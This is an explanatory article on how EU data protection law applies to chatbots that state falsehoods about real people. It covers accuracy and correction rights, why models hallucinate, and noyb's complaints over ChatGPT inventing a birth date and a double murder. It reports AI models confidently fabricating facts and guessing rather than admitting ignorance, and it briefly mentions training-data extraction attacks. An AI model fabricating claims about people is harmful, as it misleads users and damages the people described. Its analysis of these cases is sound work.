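# False statements about people by AI models: accuracy, correction and erasure under data protection law

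## What the law requires and how a model comes to misstate facts about a person

A language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on language models, and they sometimes output false information about real people, such as a wrong birth date, a job the person never held, or a crime that never happened. Researchers use the term "hallucination" for a false statement that a model generates and presents as fact.

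In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires organisations to keep information about people accurate and lets those people demand its correction or deletion. An organisation can correct a customer file by changing the entry, but Christakis (2024) points out in *AI Hallucinations and Data Subject Rights under the GDPR* that language models contain no "discrete, retrievable records" about individuals. Christakis doubts that the accuracy duty in its traditional form is feasible or even appropriate for these models.

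Marit Oste, an invented example, is a bookbinder in Ghent who was born on 12 October 1971. A local newspaper once printed her date of birth in a profile, and nobody else has published it. A customer asks a chatbot when Oste was born and gets the answer 19 May 1968.

### The duties and rights in the GDPR

Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person, the data subject. The definition does not require the information to be true. If it did, the right in Article 16 to correct "inaccurate personal data" would never apply. Oste's real birth date and the wrong one are therefore both personal data about her.

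The duties fall on the controller, meaning the body that decides why and how to process personal data. For a consumer chatbot that is ordinarily the company that runs it. (Where one company builds its product on another's model, the split depends on the facts and the contracts, and Christakis leaves that case aside.)

The accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify, without delay, data that are inaccurate given the purposes of the processing. The word "reasonable" lets a company argue that a step would be too expensive or technically difficult, and whether the same words count as accurate can depend on the purpose for which they are processed. Under Article 5(2) the controller must also be able to demonstrate compliance, so Oste should not have to prove that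 the company was careless.

Before she can correct anything, she has to find out what data the controller holds about her. Article 15 entitles her to ask whether it is processing her data, to get a copy, and to learn the purposes, the recipients, the planned storage period and, if the data came from somewhere else, whatever the controller knows about the source. Under Article 12, which also covers her other requests, the controller has one month to respond, with two more if the requests are complex or numerous. It cannot charge her unless it shows that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If it does not act on a request, it has to give reasons and tell her that she can complain to a regulator or go to court.

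The right to rectification in Article 16 lets people have inaccurate personal data about them corrected without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a statement of their own. The right to complete data could matter for chatbots, because an answer can mislead by omission, for example by reporting someone's arrest without mentioning their acquittal.

Erasure, in Article 17, is narrower than its nickname, the "right to be forgotten", suggests. It applies on six grounds:

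- the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes of the processing;
- the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rested, and no other legal ground supports it;
- the person objects under Article 21, and the controller has no overriding grounds to continue (an objection to direct marketing needs no weighing);
- the controller has processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law obliges the controller to delete the data;
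- the controller collected the data in connection with offering an online service to a child.

Inaccuracy is not one of the grounds for erasure listed in Article 17(1) of the GDPR. Someone who wants a false statement deleted rather than corrected must either argue that a controller in breach of the accuracy principle is processing the data unlawfully, or rely directly on Article 5(1)(d), which lists erasure and rectification as alternatives.

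The right to erasure has exceptions. The controller can keep data so far as the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or public task, for public health, for archiving, research or statistics that deletion would seriously impair, or for legal claims. The exception for expression and information matters most for chatbots, especially when the person is a politician or other public figure. But the processing has to be *necessary* for that freedom, and it is hard to see how processing a false birth date for a bookbinder could be. Article 16 has no such list of exceptions, though Article 85 requires national legislatures to reconcile data protection with free expression and to exempt journalism and academic, artistic or literary work where that is needed to reconcile the two.

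Article 18 lets Oste demand that the controller restrict processing while it checks a fact she contests, which broadly means storing the data and doing nothing else with them. The GDPR defines restriction as the marking of stored data, which again assumes that there is an entry to mark. After a correction or deletion, Article 19 requires the controller to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or disproportionately hard. On the article's wording, those recipients include the customer who read the wrong date.

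The right to object under Article 21 does not depend on any error. A person can object, on grounds relating to her particular situation, when the controller relies on a public task or on its "legitimate interests" to process her data. AI companies usually rely on legitimate interests to train on public web pages. After an objection, the controller must stop processing the data unless it shows compelling grounds that override the person's interests or needs the data for legal claims.

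If the company does not help, Oste can complain in her own country to a supervisory authority, the public regulator that enforces data protection law. A company that operates across the EU answers mainly to its lead authority, the regulator of the country where it has its main establishment, so the Irish regulator in Dublin may well handle a complaint made in Ghent. Article 58 allows these authorities to demand information, obtain access to premises and equipment, issue reprimands, order rectification or erasure, and ban processing. They can also order a company to bring its processing into line "in a specified manner and within a specified period", which on its face would let a regulator prescribe the technical means of a correction as well as the result.

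Under Article 83 of the GDPR, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the basic principles, including accuracy, or the rights in Articles 12 to 22. The 4% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. Regulators must weigh the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether it was deliberate or negligent, and what the company did to limit the damage.

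Some of this may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and EU rules on cookies, data and AI to cut compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The member states announced their agreed position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026, *Digital rulebook*). According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, they want to keep the existing definition of personal data, and the EU institutions will negotiate next.

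### Accuracy depends on purpose

The leading case on what counts as inaccurate personal data concerns an accountancy exam. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed the same open-book exam four times and then asked the examining institute for all the personal data it held about him. The institute sent him 17 documents but withheld his exam script, saying it was not personal data. The Irish regulator agreed, and the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts.

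In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU ruled in Nowak's favour under the GDPR's predecessor, which had a closely similar accuracy clause. The court read "any information" broadly, to include opinions and assessments, as long as their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments both met that test.

The regulator had worried that if an exam script is personal data, a candidate could use the right of rectification to correct his wrong answers. The CJEU held that he cannot. Whether data are accurate depends on why they were collected, and an exam script is meant to show what the candidate knew on the day. His mistakes help show that, so a script full of errors is an accurate record. It would be inaccurate if, for example, the institute mixed up the papers and attributed another candidate's answers to him.

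The CJEU's *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025) applied the same approach under the GDPR itself. According to the court's press release, *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), an Iranian national, VP, obtained refugee status in Hungary in 2014 on the basis of a transgender identity, with medical certificates stating that VP's gender identity was male. But the asylum authority registered VP as female, and in 2022 it refused to change the entry without proof of surgery. The judges left the final assessment to the Hungarian court but strongly indicated that, if the register recorded gender in order to identify the person, the accurate entry would appear to be the gender VP lived in, not the one assigned at birth. They also ruled that a controller may ask for evidence that is relevant, sufficient and reasonable to require, but that a state may never insist on evidence of surgery.

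Neither case involved a machine that generates text, so they apply to Oste only by analogy, and the analogy can be argued both ways. The wrong birth date seems closer to the mixed-up papers, since a date that is not hers has ended up under her name. *Deldits* supports this reading, because the judges looked at how the register used the entry. A company could respond that its chatbot's purpose is to produce plausible text, so the wrong date resembles a wrong exam answer and accurately shows what the model outputs. But an examiner reads a script to find out what the candidate knows, whereas Oste's customer read the answer to find out when she was born. If the customer had asked for a short story about a bookbinder called Marit Oste, the purpose would have been different, and an invented birthday would arguably not be inaccurate.

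The ruling on evidence also helps her. A copy of an identity card should be enough to prove a birth date. Someone whom a chatbot has accused of a crime will find it harder to disprove the claim, because few documents prove that something never happened.

### How training turns text into weights

We have to look at how companies build a model to see where the wrong date came from. They start with training data, a vast collection of text from sources such as web pages, books and articles. Software cuts this text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which can become D/EEP/SEE/K.

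The model consists of weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Large models have billions of weights, which start out more or less random. Suppose the training software reaches the sentence "Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879". It feeds in the tokens up to "14", and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Say it gives "March" a probability of 0.02. The software scores this prediction by calculating the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Here the loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. It would have been 0 if the model had given "March" a probability of 1.

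The software then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and shifts each weight slightly in that direction. Afterwards the model might assign "March" a probability of 0.021. The software repeats this process over trillions of tokens, and the average loss falls. In the notation of Kalai and colleagues, training minimises the expected value of −log p̂(x), where x is a piece of text drawn from the training data and p̂(x) is the probability the model assigns to it.

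After training, the company may still have the documents on its servers, but the model does not retrieve them. The Einstein sentence remains in the model only as small changes to a great many weights. Countless other sentences also changed those weights, so no weight is specific to Einstein. Even so, a model can reproduce text that recurs often enough in its training data, which researchers call memorisation. Regulators disagree about whether memorisation means that weights can be personal data.

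### Why an obscure person's birth date comes out wrong

Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training data. Each occurrence adjusts the weights in the same direction, until the right date has nearly all the probability. Oste's birthday appears once, in a newspaper profile, if the company's collection includes that newspaper. The profile adjusts the weights only slightly, and other people's birthdays adjust them toward many other dates. The model does reliably learn that a date follows the words "was born on", so it fluently generates one in the right format, even though it has almost no information about the correct day.

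In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, their paper's lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered "03-07" (7 March or 3 July), 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. The researchers also asked three popular chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title and year, all of them wrong, and two also named a university. None of the chatbots had searched the web.

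Their paper also proves that some errors of this kind are to be expected even if every document in the training data is true. The proof uses the model to sort a set of statements, half of them true and half random errors, by counting as valid any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. The rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it missorts these statements, minus some correction terms. Misspellings are easy to sort because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so learning other people's birthdays doesn't help the model with Oste's.

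For arbitrary facts of this sort the authors get a more concrete result. Let *sr*, the singleton rate, be the share of training examples whose question comes up with an answer exactly once. With at least 99% probability, a model trained on N examples has an error rate of at least

sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where 364 is the number of wrong dates for each birthday. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text, and ordinary training tends to make it small. If a fifth of the examples are singletons and N is 100 million, the bound comes to about 18%, minus δ. With N at 10,000 the correction terms swallow it entirely and it says nothing.

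The singleton rate is a proxy, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for the facts missing from the training data. If many birthdays appeared only once, many others probably never appeared. The result does not mean that models go wrong on the facts they have seen once. It is uncomfortable for someone in Oste's position, because the model may contain no trace of her birthday, right or wrong.

The result covers only base models, which have just completed this first stage of training, and it gives an average over many questions, not a prediction about any one person. Errors are also avoidable in principle. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise output "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would poorly match the way people write. Determining a finished chatbot's error rate requires measurements, such as those in the Canadian regulators' 2026 findings on ChatGPT.

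After the first stage, companies train the model further, partly to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues think models still guess because of how benchmarks are scored. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong, and "I don't know" earns the same zero as a mistake. A blind guess at Oste's birthday has a one in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is slightly above zero. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points, and the expected score of a blind guess falls well below zero.

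Other false statements come from errors in the training documents. If the newspaper had misprinted Oste's birth date and ten websites had copied it, the model would have learned the misprint just as it learned Einstein's birthday. Part of the theory does not count such errors as hallucinations. *Innovation* (2026) explains that, in the framework behind this line of work, a "fact" is just a statement that the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates only when it generates something absent from Wikipedia. Under the GDPR, a repeated misprint is still inaccurate, and a low hallucination rate on this definition would be no defence to a complaint about it.

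### Answers from the weights and answers from a search

So far the chatbot has answered from its weights alone, but many chatbots can also search the web. The software sends a query to a search engine, adds passages from the results to the prompt, and has the model generate an answer from the enlarged prompt. This does not change the weights. If the search finds the newspaper profile, Oste's real birth date will be in the prompt and the model will probably copy it. But the search may find nothing, a different Marit Oste, or a page with a mistake. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucinations but say it is not a complete solution, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search does not find the answer.

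A person who wants to complain about a false answer benefits from knowing whether it came from a search or from the model's weights. If it came from a search, the controller can name the source under Article 15, and the person can ask the publisher to correct it. A false answer from the weights usually has no single source to name. The same chatbot may give the right date with search switched on and the wrong one with it off, so it helps to note the search setting when recording a false answer.

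### Three places for a correction

If the company accepts that it must do something about 19 May 1968, it could work on the training data, the weights or the output (the text the model produces in answer to a prompt).

The GDPR is easiest to apply to the training data, which consist of documents that an engineer can search for Oste's name. In her case, the search finds a newspaper profile that gives her birthday correctly, so there is nothing in it to rectify. Deleting the profile would remove the only true information about her birthday. The company could add more documents with the right date, but changes to the training data affect only models trained afterwards.

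Researchers have developed two ways to change an existing model's weights. Model editing makes a small, targeted change meant to alter one stated fact, and unlearning aims to make the model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. Both are difficult because the weights that affect what the model says about Oste also affect everything else it says. If the wrong date was a blind guess, 19 May might not be stored anywhere in the weights, and the next customer to ask might get 2 February. Rectification would then mean adding a fact to the weights for the first time, and there would be nothing definite to erase.

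The remaining option is to correct the output. The company can install an output filter, which is software outside the weights that blocks or changes text before the user sees it, or make the chatbot run a search whenever someone asks about Oste. Either can be in place within days. But a filter that blocks her name blocks true statements as well as false ones, which is bad for a bookbinder who wants customers to find her, and a filter that catches only "19 May 1968" will miss 2 February. A filter also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs a copy of them without it can get the wrong date again. Whether this kind of correction satisfies Article 16 depends largely on whether the personal data are only the sentence the customer read, or also something in the weights that produced it.

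## A wrong birth date and an invented murder: two complaints against OpenAI

Real people have already experienced what happens to Marit Oste in the example. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that brings test cases under the GDPR, has filed two complaints against OpenAI over false statements by ChatGPT, one about a birth date and one about a double murder that never took place. Christakis mentions an earlier complaint, made in 2023 by a privacy and security researcher in Poland after he failed to get OpenAI to correct information about him.

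### The birth date

noyb went to the Austrian regulator on 29 April 2024, on behalf of someone it described only as a public figure. Max Schrems, the group's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly answered questions about his birthday with wrong information, when it could have output that it did not have the date.

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused, saying it could not correct data in ChatGPT. It generally maintained that "factual accuracy in large language models remains an area of active research". If the date came from the model's weights, this was a fair description of the problem.

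OpenAI had a filter that could block answers to prompts containing Schrems's name, but it would block all information about him, not only the date. According to noyb's account, which Christakis quotes, OpenAI also argued that because Schrems is a public figure, a complete block would infringe its freedom to inform and the public's right to be informed. That is a good reason not to block his name, but it does not justify the wrong date, which informs nobody, and OpenAI neither corrected the date nor applied the block.

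Other people have met the same obstacle. In its privacy policy, which Christakis also quotes, OpenAI warned that it might not be able to correct every inaccuracy and invited people in that case to request the removal of their data from ChatGPT's output. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, set up a taskforce on ChatGPT in 2023. In its May 2024 report, the taskforce wrote that OpenAI suggests users "shift from rectification to erasure" when ChatGPT's technical complexity rules out a correction, a passage that Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* highlights.

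The shift can disadvantage the person because erasure, unlike rectification, has an exception for freedom of expression. A politician who asks for one wrong fact to be corrected may therefore end up in a procedure that lets the company refuse because the public has an interest in the politician. By 2026 OpenAI offered a form for this. Its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains that people may be able to stop "certain personal information" about them from appearing in answers if it is inaccurate, excessive or irrelevant. That sounds narrower than blocking a whole name, but the page still classes such requests as erasure or objection.

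Schrems had also asked for his data under Article 15. OpenAI replied without saying which data about him it was processing, where they had come from or who had received them. Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at noyb, answered that a company can clearly keep records of its training data and so have at least some idea of its sources. Even with perfect records, OpenAI might have been unable to trace the birth date, because a date the model guessed would have no source. But it could have searched the training documents for Schrems's name and told him what it found. OpenAI wrote to him again in June 2024, and noyb noted in its case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, that this answer still seemed incomplete.

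noyb accused OpenAI of breaching both the accuracy principle and the right of access. It wanted the Austrian regulator to investigate how the company keeps personal data accurate, order it to answer the access request and bring its processing into line with the GDPR, and impose a fine.

De Graaf went further in public, arguing that nobody may use a system to generate data about individuals if it cannot produce accurate and transparent results. Taken literally, this would stop every current chatbot from answering questions about people, because all of them sometimes get such questions wrong. In support, noyb cited a New York Times report that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time. Those figures are for early chatbots and are not specific to statements about people, so they are weak evidence of how often someone in Schrems's position would encounter a false answer today.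 A regulator could agree with noyb about Schrems and still impose a narrower rule, such as requiring OpenAI to make ChatGPT decline questions about birthdays when it has no reliable date.

### The invented murder

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian from Trondheim with three sons. In the complaint it filed for him, noyb (2025) says he has never held public office, has a job that keeps him out of the public eye, and has never faced a criminal charge. He asked ChatGPT, "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?"

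The answer described a man known for a tragedy in which two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, were found dead in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. According to the answer, a court convicted him of murdering them and of trying to murder his third son, and sentenced him to 21 years in prison, Norway's maximum. The answer also described the case as widely covered in the media and as having raised questions about mental health.

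None of the crimes happened, but the story had the right city, Trondheim, and the right number and sex of the children, and noyb says that the gap between the two ages was eerily close to the real one. The group does not explain how the true details got into the story. The training data may have contained something about Holmen. Some of the matches could also be luck, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities and any story with two dead sons and a surviving one involves three boys.

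The answer gave Holmen's full name, his town and details of his family, which together identify him in a way that a common name alone would not. These correct details also make the false story more believable to a neighbour who recognises them. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), Holmen says that some people think there is no smoke without fire, and that what scares him most is that someone could read the answer and believe it.

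Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got back what noyb calls a template answer. On 20 March 2025, noyb complained to Datatilsynet, the regulator in Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR. This time it relied only on the accuracy principle, not on the rights of access, rectification and erasure. This simplifies the case because the accuracy principle binds a controller whether or not anyone has sent it a request, so the case does not depend on how Holmen worded his message or whether OpenAI answered in time.

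noyb requested an order that OpenAI delete the defamatory output and "fine-tune" the model, meaning train it further on selected examples, until it produces accurate results about Holmen. For the duration of the investigation it wanted a temporary limit on the processing of his data, with notice to everyone who had received the output. It also suggested a fine.

It is unclear what an accurate result about Holmen would be. OpenAI could train the model on a short, true biography of him, but it would have to gather more facts about a private man and make them available to anyone who asks. Holmen would presumably prefer a model that generates no biography of him. A refusal to answer would arguably satisfy the order, since it contains no false statement.

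A block on his name would have much the same effect, and OpenAI's reason for not blocking Schrems's name hardly applies to someone in whom the public has no interest. noyb would still object. It argues that the GDPR covers data inside a company's systems as much as data shown to users, and that a company that hides false information but keeps processing it is still in breach. This argument is persuasive if the company's systems still contain the false information, as they would with a customer file. But the claims about the pond and the prison sentence may have existed only in the text ChatGPT generated.

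### Whether a later correct answer settles the matter

By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint, ChatGPT was searching the web when asked who someone was, and it no longer described him as a murderer. noyb argues in its press release that the false information may still be in the model's data, even though the search now leads to a better answer. OpenAI also trains on users' conversations by default, so the story could have entered the training data after ChatGPT invented it. noyb says that, on present knowledge, Holmen could be certain of complete erasure only if OpenAI retrained the whole model. It adds that he cannot check what the company holds about him because OpenAI does not properly answer access requests.

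The first step of this argument is right. Searching does not change the model's weights, so a good answer with search on is almost no evidence of what the same model would produce with search off.

The murder story may not be in the weights. The model may have invented the original answer from patterns in crime reports, and the next person to ask might have received a different crime or a harmless biography. Later training could have added the story to the weights, but only if OpenAI used that conversation, and one document among a vast number changes the weights only slightly. A regulator could test this by having OpenAI ask the old and new models the same question many times with search off. If the story of the drowned boys kept appearing, noyb would have strong evidence that the weights contain it. If every answer were different, it would be unclear what to delete, though OpenAI would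 still have to explain why its product keeps inventing biographies of a private citizen.

The complaint is more careful than the press release. It acknowledges that the newer model may be less likely to repeat the story and says only that the original conversation still exists. That conversation is much easier to erase than any information in the weights, because it is an ordinary stored record with Holmen's name in it. OpenAI can find and delete it, and a regulator can order its deletion without having to decide what the weights contain.

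### Can probable text be inaccurate?

Techdirt's *Can ChatGPT Violate Your Privacy Rights If It Doesn’t Store Your Data?* argues that noyb's birth-date complaint goes too far, because ChatGPT stores no data about Schrems that could be wrong. But under the GDPR, processing includes using and disclosing data as well as storing it, and OpenAI's service displayed a statement about Schrems to whoever asked.

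OpenAI has a stronger argument that a chatbot is only meant to produce plausible text. The EDPB taskforce, which considered the data that go into ChatGPT separately from the output, accepted part of this argument. According to William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, it agreed that OpenAI processes data to train the model and not necessarily to provide accurate information. But the taskforce also said that users are likely to take the output as factually accurate, and it applied the accuracy principle to both input and output. Its findings do not bind the Irish regulator. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint describes them as only a "common denominator" among the national authorities, whose investigations were still running.

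The best reply to the taskforce starts from its own concession about purpose. The controller decides the purposes of processing, and it is hard to see why a user's mistaken belief should change them. If the purpose is training, a user who treats the output as an encyclopaedia entry has misunderstood the product.

However, training a model and answering a question with it are separate operations, and it would be odd to say that OpenAI answers the public's questions in order to train. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* also says that models may learn from personal information to recognise public figures, and that this helps them give "more accurate and contextually appropriate responses". That makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that accuracy was never one of its purposes.

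The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces a British version of the GDPR with the same accuracy clause. In its *Generative AI third call for evidence*, published in April 2024, the ICO said that how accurate a model must be depends on its purpose. A tool that helps game designers think up storylines may attach invented facts to real people, but one that summarises customers' complaints must be accurate about the customers. The more users rely on a model "as a source of information rather than inspiration", the more its developer should make accuracy central to design and testing.

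The ICO also distinguishes the accuracy of personal data from statistical accuracy, which is how often a system is right overall. Data protection law does not require a model to be right every time. This is a sensible standard for design, but it does little to help Holmen, because a model could be right about 99.9% of the people anyone asks about and still describe him as a murderer. The ICO left the right to rectification out of its analysis, so its guidance is more useful to a company planning a product than to a person who has already found a false statement.

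The purpose test is harder to apply to ChatGPT than to a storyline tool, because people use ChatGPT for both inspiration and information. Cripps' *Do you agree with the analysis presented by the ICO*, a response to the consultation, objects that one user's activity often combines the two. For example, someone writing a crime novel set in Trondheim may well also ask for real local history.

AI developers told the ICO that the organisations and consumers who use a model are chiefly responsible for the accuracy of its output, because they alone define the purpose. The ICO's December 2024 consultation response, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, records this claim. It also records the view of a respondent from the finance sector, who thought developers were primarily accountable for output quality even if they cannot foresee every use.

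Even if the user defines the purpose, as the developers claim, this does not help them in Holmen's case. A user who types "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" is trying to find out who he is, and the answer was false for that purpose. The same applies to a question about Schrems's birthday.

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 article, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks raise a similar question at an earlier stage, arguing that whether a hallucination is personal data at all depends on whether it appears fictional or factual. A court sentence, a month and year, and a remark about press coverage all look like reporting, so the text about Holmen should easily count as personal data. Their test is more generous to companies than the ICO's approach, however. If a reader recognises a passage as fiction, the GDPR would not apply to it, whereas under the ICO's approach the law would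 apply but allow the invention.

ChatGPT has been harder to present as mainly a writing aid since September 2026. *Brussels places ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the European Commission has designated it a very large online search engine, with 159 million users a month. The Act has its own definitions, so the designation does not decide what "purpose" means in the GDPR. Still, people use search engines to find things out, and OpenAI would have to explain why a service that the EU regulates as a search engine has some other purpose when it answers a question about a person.

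### How much accuracy the law demands

Even if the regulator agrees that the statements about Schrems and Holmen were inaccurate, it still has to decide whether OpenAI broke the law by generating them. noyb relies more on the flat requirement of accuracy in Article 5(1)(d) than on the duty to take reasonable steps. In Holmen's complaint, it infers a breach almost directly from the false output, without naming a step that OpenAI should have taken beforehand. It also quotes the warning in OpenAI's terms that output may not accurately reflect real people, and treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply. But a company can admit to errors without admitting that it failed to take reasonable steps against them.

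Christakis emphasizes the word "reasonable". He argues that companies must work to prevent and correct false outputs, but that regulators should not demand perfect accuracy, force changes to the model itself, or fine a company for every error. He would not fine a company, for example, if its chatbot guessed a celebrity's birth date wrong and harmed nobody, which is close to the facts of Schrems's complaint.

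Christakis takes the standard from case law on search engines. In *Google Spain* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine had to remove certain links about a person within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". By analogy, an AI company could refuse to remove everything about a public figure from ChatGPT, but would have to make every reasonable effort to remove inaccurate information. Christakis thinks output filters might in future be able to remove only the false part. The industry association CCIA Europe funded the study, which he describes as independent. He concedes in it that the companies' measures may not yet be sufficient.

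The comparison with search engines has a weakness. A search engine links to a page that somebody else wrote, so it seems fair that it should act mainly after a request, but OpenAI's own system composed the accusation against Holmen, and nobody else could have prevented it. The birth-date example also leaves out Schrems's complaint, which was that he had told OpenAI about the error and asked for a correction, and the company had declined. Harm affects the size of a fine under Article 83, but Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected even if the error is harmless.

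Even on Christakis's standard, Holmen has a good case. The measures Christakis lists include a classifier, a small program that detects whether a prompt probably names a person and whether that person is a public or private figure, so that the chatbot can decline to answer about private people. A regulator could ask why ChatGPT had nothing like this when Holmen typed in his name, or why it did not yet search the web for such questions. Under Article 5(2), OpenAI would have to show that it had taken the reasonable steps, and an invented double murder is serious enough to make quite costly steps reasonable. Schrems's case is less clear, because he is a public figure and the classifier would let questions about him through.

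### Whether a disclaimer cures the error

ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Christakis prefers to call such notices "explainers" because they help people understand how the system works. According to noyb, OpenAI is using the small-print notice to try to escape a duty that no notice can remove.

The EDPB taskforce's position was closer to noyb's. It wanted companies to state explicitly that generated text may be biased or made up, which it thought would help prevent misunderstandings. But it concluded that these measures are "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). The taskforce also thought it unfair for a company to pass the risk of errors on to the people concerned. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data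 Brief* reads this as ruling out a "risk transfer" through terms and conditions. Holmen's case illustrates the problem, because he would have had the most to lose from the answer even if every reader had accepted OpenAI's terms. However, the taskforce did not name a measure that would be sufficient, which leaves companies that want to comply without much guidance.

Labels have a larger role in the ICO's scheme. For consumer services, the ICO lists possible measures such as marking outputs as not factually accurate, giving confidence scores, and researching whether users understand and follow the information they get. It also says the organisation offering the service should make sure that people do not use it for tasks it is too inaccurate for. One law firm warned in the consultation that if communication and disclaimers were enough, developers might put less effort into making their models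 accurate. In December 2024 the ICO kept its position largely unchanged, but acknowledged that it had received little evidence on whether the technical measures work.

How much a disclaimer helps depends on the product it is attached to. If an app writes comic obituaries of living people, every reader can see from a clear label that the content is invented, and no one uses the app to find facts. ChatGPT's notice appears under every answer, whether the answer gives Einstein's birthday or Holmen's invented prison sentence, so a reader cannot tell from it which answer to doubt. A careful reader could search for the supposedly famous trial and become suspicious on finding nothing, but Holmen worries about readers who won't check.

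A general notice is weaker still after someone has complained. Before that, OpenAI could at least say that it did not know which of its answers were wrong. Once Schrems had pointed out the error, the company knew of a specific false statement, which a notice neither erases nor rectifies. (Defamation law has its own rules on disclaimers, and there they have helped OpenAI more.)

It would help if ChatGPT marked the particular statement as doubtful or did not make it. noyb complained that ChatGPT gave wrong birthdays when it could have output that it lacked the data. The ICO suggests confidence scores, and Christakis wants companies to do more to avoid "overconfident but incorrect outputs about individuals". Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong guesses when models are scored, to encourage the same behaviour. Schrems and Holmen would have had little to complain about if ChatGPT had not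 guessed, and this remedy does not depend on knowing what the weights contain.

### Where the complaints stand

Both cases are now with Ireland's Data Protection Commission, because OpenAI has its main EU establishment in Dublin. The Austrian regulator first tried to broker a settlement between Schrems and OpenAI, and in September 2024 it concluded that it did not have sole authority over the case. The Irish regulator passed Schrems's complaint to its complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025, almost nine months after noyb filed it. Noyb's log has no later entries and still listed the case as pending in December 2025.

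noyb tried to keep Holmen's complaint in Norway. It directed the complaint at OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office was mainly a sales operation with no real say over the model. By 30 June 2025 the Irish regulator was nevertheless the lead authority, according to noyb's log of that case. Jansen reported in mid-October 2026 that the Irish regulator was handling the complaint, and no decision in either case has come to light since.

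The Data Protection Commission has meanwhile published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a long review of its work supervising AI from 2021 to 2025. The review's chapter of observations on AI technologies has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy.

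## Whether model weights contain personal data

noyb's claim that OpenAI may still hold false data about Holmen, although ChatGPT no longer calls him a murderer, depends on whether a model's weights can contain personal data at all. If they can, the rights to access, rectification and erasure reach into the weights, and a company may have to alter or retrain its model. If they cannot, those rights cover only the text that goes into a chatbot and the text that comes out. Businesses that merely use a model have a stake in this too, because anyone who keeps a copy on an office server might be storing personal data about a great many strangers.

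### The Hamburg argument

*Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) published in July 2024, argues that model weights contain no personal data. The commissioner limits this argument to the model itself and accepts that a chatbot's other parts, which include an interface, filters and often a web search, can process personal data.

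The commissioner's argument starts with tokens, the pieces into which software cuts text. The German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen" ("Mia Müller has lied") becomes M, ia, Mü, ller, hat, gel, ogen and a full stop. The same M and ogen appear in an unrelated sentence about language models, and gel can also begin *gelb* ("yellow"). The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that places it in relation to other tokens. Training makes ller a likely continuation of Mü. In the commissioner's view, this reflects a pattern in German and contains no information about a woman called Müller.

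The legal step concerns the word "relating" in the definition of personal data. HmbBfDI reviews what the CJEU has treated as personal data, including IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers. Each serves to point to a particular person or to something that belongs to one. Tokens and embeddings have no such function, so the commissioner concludes that they do not relate to anyone, whatever means somebody might have of identifying a person from them.

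The commissioner gives several responses to research in which models were made to reproduce names and addresses from their training data. A plausible output may match the training data by coincidence, and confirming a match requires access to that data, which companies rarely publish. Under the CJEU's case law, a means of identification also does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes disproportionate effort, and the commissioner thinks extraction attacks could fail on both grounds. One well-known attack cost only about $200 in queries, but that figure excludes the researchers' expertise, their time and the nine terabytes of text against which they checked the results.

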